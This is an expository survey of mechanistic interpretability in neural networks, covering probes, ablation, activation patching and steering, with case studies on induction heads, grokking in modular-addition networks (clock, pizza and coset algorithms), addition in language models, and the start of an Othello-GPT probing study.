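# Discovering empirical regularities in opaque learned models

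## What counts as a regularity, and how one is proposed and tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the function's general form and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights gradually, over many examples, until the outputs are good enough. A language model's outputs are good when they give a high probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. Nobody chooses the individual weights or writes down the method the trained network uses to reach its answers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand this method and almost never do. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover the method after training, and its mechanistic branch looks for the mechanisms inside the network.

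Opaque models are hard to understand even when researchers have full access to them. A researcher with a copy of the network can read every weight, compute every intermediate value, repeat any run exactly and change any number to see what happens, which is more access than any biologist has ever had. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a paradox in which researchers have complete knowledge at the lowest level but no obvious way to turn it into an understanding of what the whole system does. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for what somebody wants to find out. On that definition, reading all the weights does very little to reduce a network's opacity.

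A study of a much simpler machine suggests how hard it can be to understand a system from its parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The simulation was exact enough to run Donkey Kong. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level. The analyses found plenty of structure, but nothing like the account of instructions, registers and adders that an engineering student could give. A large language model has billions of weights, and there is no established account of how it works to check the results against.

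### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. Each list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any point is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

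The components that write are attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at every position up to that one, and gives the most weight to the positions whose keys match best. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. It then copies a transformed version of the information there into the current position. Neurons are single units that each output one number and work on one position at a time. A component's activation is the number or list of numbers it produces for a given input.

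A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed combination of the numbers, such as twice the first minus half the second. Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated the whole space of the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single entry rather than to a direction that combines several. Researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction, and "circuit" for a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

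### What a regularity is

A regularity is a pattern in a network's behaviour, activations or weights that holds over many inputs, and sometimes over many networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi relate this idea to compression. An equation and a starting point can reproduce a long table of an idealised pendulum's positions over an hour, and they also predict the next hour. Similarly, a statement about a network is worth keeping if it replaces thousands of observations and correctly predicts new ones. Compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't explain it.

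Regularities in behaviour relate inputs to outputs. For example, after a name has appeared once in a text, the model predicts its second half more confidently when the name appears again. Regularities in representation relate inputs to activations, as when the value along some direction tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Regularities in computation link the other two kinds, as when particular parts of the network read that direction and change the output in a specific way as a result.

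Evidence for one kind of regularity does not settle whether the others hold. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point using the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. Knowing that a cash register adds does not settle whether it works in decimal or binary, or whether it is built from gears or silicon. Likewise, a network can answer every question about grammar correctly while using a method that no grammarian would recognise.

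The regularities of most interest here are those that were not on the researcher's list of concepts or mechanisms before the search began. The search itself can still rest on assumptions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no search is free of theory. Even someone using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into a few directions from a large learned set) assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. The tool limits the form a discovery can take, but the content can still surprise the researcher.

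### Two directions, one set of steps

Sharkey and colleagues divide the methods into reverse engineering and concept-based work. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart, describe what each component does, and then test the description. In concept-based work, they start with a concept and look for the components that correspond to it. These are roughly the bottom-up and top-down directions, although He and colleagues apply the two labels to whole schools of research, with mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up. Labeling whole schools this way fits badly in practice, because a single project often changes direction halfway. For example, a researcher browsing activations may see something odd and then have a hypothesis to test.

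Top-down and bottom-up searches fail in different ways. A top-down search can find only what is on its list, and it may find a concept that the network represents but never uses. A bottom-up search can find a pattern that nobody has named, but it can also produce many suggestive pictures that a determined researcher could use to support almost any explanation.

Neuroscientists also use "top-down" and "bottom-up" for a related disagreement, which Rosas, Luppi and colleagues describe in a 2025 comment, *Top-down and bottom-up neuroscience*, as one between two research cultures. Bottom-up researchers want firm evidence and will narrow the question to get it, as Eric Kandel did when he studied memory as habituation in a sea slug. Top-down researchers start with the large question and accept rough answers at first. They can question whether a slug's habituation is still memory, while bottom-up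 researchers can question whether correlations between centimetre-sized brain regions are still biology. The comment proposes computational models as common ground, and Luppi and Rosas (2026) answer a response to it in *Reply to 'Top-down and bottom-up neuroscience as collections of practices'*. Their distinction concerns the size of the question more than whether the concept or the data comes first, but it has a parallel in interpretability, where some researchers study very small networks much as Kandel studied the sea slug.

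Whichever direction a project takes, the steps are the same. Researchers notice or guess at a pattern, state it precisely enough that a result could contradict it, and derive a prediction about untried inputs. They then change the relevant part of the network to see whether the output changes as the statement implies. They run the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism, to learn what results the method produces when there is nothing to find. They also test whether the pattern holds on new inputs and in other networks.

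Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that many projects were skipping several of these steps. They objected to building intuitions from striking pictures without then testing them. One example was the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, so the maps could hardly have been showing what the network had learned.

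Their remedy starts with the wording of the claim. Their example of a very weak hypothesis is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, which no experiment could refute. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but their existence shows little. An average hypothesis predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy. A strong hypothesis predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves will hurt accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a prediction for the alternative explanation, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. In that case, removing the curve direction should do more damage than removing any single neuron.

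New inputs can also help distinguish between rival explanations. Kästner and Crook describe how researchers found neurons in an image classifier, InceptionV1, that seemed to detect curves. The neurons might instead have been responding to a limited set of curved objects that happened to be in the photographs. To test this, the researchers drew artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded.

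### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's activations. For example, one could collect activations from thousands of sentences and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. But probes detect correlations, so this result doesn't show that the network uses the information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, accept an activation as a representation of a property only if it meets three conditions, of which a probe tests only the first: the activation carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the activation misrepresent the property, with a predictable effect on the output.

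Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing the component's contribution and measuring what gets worse. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) ablates a head by replacing its output with its average output over a set of tasks, then counts how many answers the model still gets right. Using the average disrupts the model less than using zero, which can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. A drop in accuracy shows that the model, as it stands, depends on that component for that task.

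Removing a component and seeing what fails does not show what the component is for. When Jonas and Kording removed transistors from their simulated chip, 1,565 of the removals made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three of the games they tried. A few stopped only one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, that one game needed and another did not. A removal that has little effect can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos cite a language network with a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a review was positive. Removing it barely affected the network's ability to label sentiment, presumably because other units carried the same information.

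In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Yin and Steinhardt give a model a prompt containing worked examples with shuffled answers. They then replace one head's activation with its average from prompts with correct answers, and measure how much the score of the right answer rises. A rise shows that the activation carries something about the task and that later layers respond to it. This comes closest to Harding's condition about misrepresentation, because the inserted activation carries information that is not true of the current input.

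Steering adds a direction to the activations to make the output more likely to express a concept. Yin and Steinhardt sum the average outputs of selected heads on a task, such as giving a country's capital, and add the resulting vector to the residual stream a third of the way up the model. In most of their models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffled answers, though the mid-sized Pythia 2.8B was an exception. Successful steering shows that adding the direction is sufficient to change behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on the direction without intervention, because a large enough addition may change the output through a mechanism that ordinary inputs never use.

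### Induction heads

The attention heads that complete "A B ... A" with "B" are a good short example because researchers have carried out every step on them, and the conclusion that first seemed final turned out not to be the last.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a tiny transformer with two attention layers and no neurons. They measured how strongly each second-layer head used the output of each first-layer head, after subtracting the amount expected from random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs showed almost no connection, but a group of second-layer heads used the output of one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. A software bug distorted their original diagram of these connections, and they later published a corrected one. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, heads in this group often attended to earlier instances of the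 token that came next.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that one paragraph of a well-known book is weak evidence, so they stated their guess explicitly. They proposed that an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely as the next output. If this is right, the heads should work even on meaningless text. They gave the model a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times, and the heads attended to the tokens the hypothesis predicted.

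They could also explain the mechanism. The first-layer head writes, at each position, a record of the token just before it. The second-layer head builds its keys from those records, so a query for "A" matches the position immediately after the earlier "A", where "B" is. They checked this explanation against the weights. Both matching and copying should make certain matrices give extra weight to the tokens they receive, and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. Random matrices have positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure. Every induction head in the model had strongly positive values for both matching and copying. The mechanism needs two heads in sequence, so a model with one attention layer should not have it, and the one-layer models did not.

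*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) first defines an induction head in a way that works for any model. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). The paper then hypothesizes that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. It measures this improvement as the difference between the model's loss, its penalty for poor predictions, at the 500th token and at the 50th.

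"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Afterwards, the models were better at predicting the later syllables of "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

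Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key one position earlier, replacing k_j with σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_{j−1}, where α is a learned number for each head and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" does the job of the missing first-layer head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they had not done before, and deeper models developed it earlier. Ablation gave the most direct evidence, since removing induction heads from small models without neurons eliminated almost all in-context learning.

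They had no ablations for the largest models and graded their evidence there as correlational. They also had only about 15 snapshots of those models' training, which makes a coincidence in timing weaker evidence. As an alternative explanation, they suggested that the models might have been learning to combine layers in general at that moment, with induction heads as one of several results. The timing could not rule this out.

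There was a second gap, between two meanings of in-context learning. Many people use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model does the next one. Olsson and colleagues knew this but chose the loss measure because it was more general, on the understanding that the two correlate on average. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gave an early reason to doubt this. It traced few-shot learning in the model GPT-J to particular heads. Some of the heads with large effects attended to the example answers as an induction head might, but on repeated random tokens they did not behave as induction heads at all.

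Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on the patching experiment with shuffled answers. The top 2 per cent of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven models, and overlapped by between 5 and 15 per cent in the other five. But the scores were correlated, with the typical function-vector head at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some heads with fairly high function-vector scores.

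When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads, much as earlier studies had found. When they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, the effect shrank, and in models above a billion parameters it was about the same as for random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. They chose the heads on one set of tasks and measured accuracy on others, so the result does not come from testing on the same data. On the loss measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, though the margin narrowed as models grew.

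The regularity that Elhage and colleagues described has held up well, but the broad claim about its importance has not, at least for few-shot learning. Both groups ran ablations, but their conclusions differed because of the choice of measure, a control for overlapping heads, and the size of the models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study limited to that scale would have missed the difference.

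Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads may still help the network learn function-vector heads, which are a more complex mechanism. In the seven models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, which then declined, and no function-vector head became an induction head. They suggest testing the conjecture by removing the induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

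## A small network that learned modular addition

Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. When p is 12, this works like adding hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 gives 2. The possible sums fill a table with p rows and p columns. Small networks trained on tables like this behaved in a way that puzzled researchers. Attempts to explain that behavior led to one of the most complete accounts of any trained network, though the account has since needed several revisions.

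Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of such tables and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol that revealed neither its digits nor its order, so the network had to infer the missing entries from the ones it was given. In one run, on division modulo 97, they trained the network on half of the table. It got almost all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half it barely improved until step 100,000, and it came close to perfect only after about a million. Networks that have memorised their training data do not usually improve much on new data afterwards. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

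They also found that weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the data the networks needed, compared with most other changes to training. When they plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers tended to lie on circles or cylinders, but they did not work out how the network used these shapes.

### Reading the algorithm off the weights

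Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reproduced the puzzle in a network small enough to analyse part by part. The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was a, b and an equals sign, and its output was a score for each possible answer, of which there were 113 because they set p to 113. They trained it with weight decay for 40,000 passes over 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs. It soon got every training pair right, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

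The search began bottom-up, when Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, noticed that the network's internals were periodic. A coloured grid of a neuron's activation for every pair (a, b) shows the same pattern repeating at regular intervals in both directions, and the attention weights look similar. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda recalled staring at the weights for a week and a half before working out the algorithm, then spending another week or two refining it. He stressed that the algorithm had not been obvious in advance.

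Because the patterns repeated, a Fourier transform was the natural next step. It rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers is exactly a constant plus sine and cosine waves at 56 frequencies, where frequency k completes k cycles over the list. The transform shows whether a few of these waves are enough to approximate the list well, which they would not be for random numbers. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding, the table that gives each number its initial vector. Only six frequencies had a significant size there, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

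The algorithm they read off treats each number as a rotation. For each frequency k, the embedding stores cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which fix a point on a circle, and does the same for b. This is easier than it sounds, because the network needs only 113 values of each wave and can keep them in a table. The hard part is combining the two rotations, which requires multiplying waves in a by waves in b:

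cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The attention heads and neurons compute these products. The output weights then rotate the result backwards by each candidate answer c and add up the frequencies, giving

score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where αₖ is the strength of frequency k. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since p is prime, that happens only when c is the right answer, and because a circle closes on itself, the "modulo p" part takes no extra work.

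A small case can be done by hand. Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 is three sevenths of a turn and 5 is five sevenths. Together they make one full turn and a seventh, and turning back by one seventh returns to the start. The scores for all seven candidates, with each strength set to 1, are:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
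|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answer. With both frequencies, the margin rises to 1.60, because both give the right answer their highest score but have different wrong answers as their runners-up.

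With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the nearest wrong answers, which score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. To make the right answer ten times as probable as one of these, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500, which takes large weights, and weight decay penalises those. Any other single frequency has the same problem with different wrong answers. At frequency 14, the candidates 8 away from the right answer score 0.998. They score −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves nearly cancels them out. Candidates 16 away still score about 0.99 and 0.96 at these two frequencies, but adding frequency 52 lowers their total because its wave is well below zero there.

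### Tests of the formula

The formula has only five strengths to adjust, yet it accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores (113 for each of 12,769 pairs). When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell by about 80 per cent. This suggests that much of what the formula left out was noise.

They ran similar tests on the network's parts. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variation. Replacing all 433 with their expressions raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed the network's performance, but removing any other frequency did not. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies,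 which varied from network to network.

Nanda said on AXRP that it was "reasonable to take issue with" how these ablations removed a frequency. A wave is a pattern across inputs, so no single run of the network contains one. The researchers therefore ran every pair first and then edited the complete grid of results. Another test avoids this problem by using the ten directions, two per frequency, along which the output weights read from the neurons, since these exist in every run. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

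### Before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network, using two measures they defined. Restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies kept in the scores, and it shows how well the network would do with the wave algorithm alone. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, and a network that had memorised the pairs should still get them right.

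For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 its ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was increasingly relying on the waves. Test accuracy jumped only later, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. Until then, the memorised part added so much noise on unseen pairs that the network did worse than random guessing.

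Researchers can compute these measures only in hindsight, because they must first know the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as typical of progress measures and calls grokking the setting where they have worked most completely. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Restricted loss kept falling during the last phase, so building the circuit and cleaning up were not entirely separate.

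Later work showed that grokking can occur without the wave algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, eliminated it on algorithmic tasks, and traced it to the overall size of the weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, which has no hidden circuits to form. According to the review, Varma and colleagues proposed that in neural networks a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. Their account correctly predicted two new effects. A network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalise if training continues on too little data, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data may generalise only partly.

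When a network first has the algorithm may depend on what counts as having it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained simpler networks on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they reached only 0.40 per cent accuracy. It then extracted the phase of each neuron's main wave (the point at which the wave starts) and used those phases to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8 per cent. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. But the researchers supplied the idealised networks' clean wave shapes, so the result shows that the failing networks had suitable phases and is weaker evidence about whether they could use them.

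### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had normal attention. In the other, they held the attention weights constant so that the network could not use attention to multiply a by b. Both networks learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but they used the circles differently. The network with normal attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, and the other used a method they call the pizza.

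The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3 o'clock, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9 o'clock. Both pairs sum to 6, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint if it treats opposite sides of the centre alike. This requires an absolute value, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints all fall at the centre.

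This weakness shows up in the scores. Each frequency contributes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

and the first factor, which the clock formula lacks, shrinks to nothing as the two inputs approach opposite points. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared its scores with both formulas. The clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variation and the pizza formula about 99 per cent. One circle alone gave this network 32.8 per cent accuracy, and three gave 91.4 per cent, since inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

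Much of the earlier evidence would have looked the same in a pizza network. Both methods use circles at a few frequencies and fail without them, so removing frequencies cannot distinguish them. The original interpretation of the first network still looks right, because the clock formula fitted its scores much better than it fits a pizza network's, and two of its attention heads multiplied waves. But the evidence could not rule out that a closely related network with the same circles might work differently. When Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the normal attention a network kept, they found a sharp transition from pizza to clock, at a point that also depended on the network's width. Some networks may combine the two methods.

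The pizza interpretation also has limits. Zhong and colleagues classify a network as a pizza by the pattern in its scores, but different circuits could produce the same pattern. They also set aside networks whose embeddings did not form clean circles, including some whose embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves. Among their fully accurate transformers, only 34 per cent of those with one layer passed the test for circles, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did.

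### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members, where any combination can be undone. The rearrangements of five objects form another group, called S5, with 120 members. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix, and takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal) as the candidate's score, which is largest for the correct candidate. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the wave algorithm is a special case.

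The evidence on S5 resembled the evidence for waves. A network trained on it used two representations, one with a single number per member and one with 4 × 4 matrices. Their traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in its scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, matching the number of entries in the two representations. Other networks used other representations and learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues called this weak universality, meaning that networks share a kind of solution but not its details.

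Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up for S5 and for the rearrangements of six objects, and came to a different conclusion. Their starting point was a histogram. One neuron's input from the first rearrangement took only a few distinct values, and members that shared a value belonged to the same coset, one of the equal-sized classes into which a smaller group inside S5 divides the whole. Almost every neuron turned out to work this way. (Power and colleagues had plotted clusters of cosets for S5 in the first paper on grokking.)

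A simple example of a coset is the set of all rearrangements that put a particular object in a particular place. A neuron adds two numbers, one that depends on the coset of the first rearrangement and one that depends on the coset of the second. These numbers cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement puts, for example, object 5 in place 1. A pair of neurons with opposite signs can therefore detect whether object 5 is in place 1. Twenty-five such facts identify any member of S5, and the process doesn't involve multiplying matrices.

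Two such different mechanisms could pass the same tests because of a mathematical coincidence. Suppose each switch adds one point to the score of every candidate that agrees with it. A candidate's score is then the number of objects it places correctly. The trace of the 4 × 4 matrix in the other account is this same number minus one, so the two mechanisms produce the same ranking of the answers. Both also imply embeddings in the same few dimensions. And because one can compute the matrices from the switches, finding the matrices in the neurons' activations doesn't show which mechanism the network uses. The evidence of Chughtai and colleagues therefore could not exclude a different way of computing the same numbers. Stander and colleagues concluded that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident of an interpretation. This was an early case of the wider problem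 that several explanations can fit the same network.

The coset reading was also incomplete, because a group with a prime number of members, such as addition modulo 113, has no smaller groups inside it except the trivial one, and so has no useful cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked for an account that would cover both readings, and tested it with compact proofs. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than checking every input. An explanation that misses an important part of the mechanism gives a poor guarantee, so this test is stricter than checking for a good fit.

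McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, loosened the idea of a coset to handle a prime modulus p. Their account is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the two cosets share only one number. When p is prime, a neuron at a given frequency responds instead to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. The network uses several frequencies, and the right answer is in the approximate coset for each one. On this view, clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same procedure. Relabelling the numbers so that every neuron has frequency 1 makes neurons from both kinds of network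 look alike.

The account also predicts that a network picking frequencies at random needs a number of them proportional to the logarithm of p for the right answer to win by a comfortable margin. For p = 113, the bound implies that six frequencies give a margin of more than 0.6 with at least 90 per cent probability, compared with 0.0015 for one frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks did grow logarithmically over a wide range of p. The account unifies these networks by leaving out how each one combines a and b, which was the point on which clocks and pizzas differed. The theory also assumes that neurons compute sine waves, and it is unclear how many of the networks without clean circles fit that assumption.

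### Why training produces waves

All these accounts describe finished networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how the waves form during training. They trained a network with 512 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23, and every neuron settled on a single frequency. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out largest, with its input and output phases closest to alignment, grows exponentially faster than the others. This would explain why the choice of frequencies looks arbitrary and changes with the starting weights.

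Single neurons remain noisy and biased, but He, Wang and colleagues prove that if the phases within each frequency spread out evenly, the errors cancel as in a majority vote. They explain grokking by treating memorisation as an incomplete version of the same competition, after which weight decay removes the remaining noise in two stages. Most of their theory assumes neurons that square their input, but their experiments used ordinary neurons.

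An analysis that starts by breaking the weights down into waves assumes that waves are the right way to look at the problem. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this objection to earlier theory and tries to derive the waves from the training data. It works out which statistics of the addition table dominate the first changes to the weights, and shows how those statistics select certain frequencies. Other researchers now treat the waves as an established answer. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses them to check whether a new method for finding features, based on how outputs respond to small changes in the weights, recovers the known features.

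### Addition in language models

Networks trained only on addition might have little in common with a model trained on text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used the clock, which had been discovered bottom-up, as the hypothesis for a top-down search of the language model GPT-J. They found that GPT-J represents a number as a helix, which combines positions around circles with a position along a line. The line makes sense because ordinary sums, unlike sums on a clock, do not wrap around.

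In their account, the model places a and b on helices at their own tokens. At the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn it into an answer. They used activation patching to find which layers mattered most. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine adjustable parameters fitted the last token's activations better than 27 directions that a standard statistical method chose to capture as much of their variation as possible.

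Kantamneni and Tegmark also found the helix for a + b in two other models, and concluded that all three use the clock algorithm. The evidence for a helical representation of the sum is stronger than the evidence for the clock, because a pizza network also ends up with waves in a + b. Finding the sum on a helix therefore does not show how the model computed it. Distinguishing the clock from the pizza algorithm would take something like Zhong and colleagues' test, which checks whether the strength of the answer depends on the difference between the inputs. Language models also need not all add in the same way. Anthropic's researchers traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku to parallel paths, one for the sum's rough size and another for its last digit.

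## An Othello-playing network and its record of the board

Work on Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, began with a hypothesis, whereas the account of modular addition grew out of a pattern noticed in the activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that learns only to continue lists of moves also keeps a record of the board those moves produce.

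The Othello study came from a dispute about language models. Some researchers had argued that a model could predict text well by memorising "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between words, without representing whatever the text describes. This is hard to check with ordinary text, but in a board game a simple program can work out the exact position after every move, and researchers can compare that position with what the network represents.

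Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an eight-by-eight board, and Black moves first. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions and far from the new disc, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the current colour of each disc.

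Li and colleagues trained one eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for every square outside the centre. Neither network was given the rules or a board, and nothing in the symbols showed which squares were neighbours. On unseen games, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. Li and colleagues then removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained the network again to check that it had not just memorised games. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still 0.02 per cent.

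### Probing for the board

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty using the activations after each layer. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest total. A nonlinear probe is a small network with its own hidden layer, so it can also respond to combinations of activations. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe got wrong at the layer where it did best.

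| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

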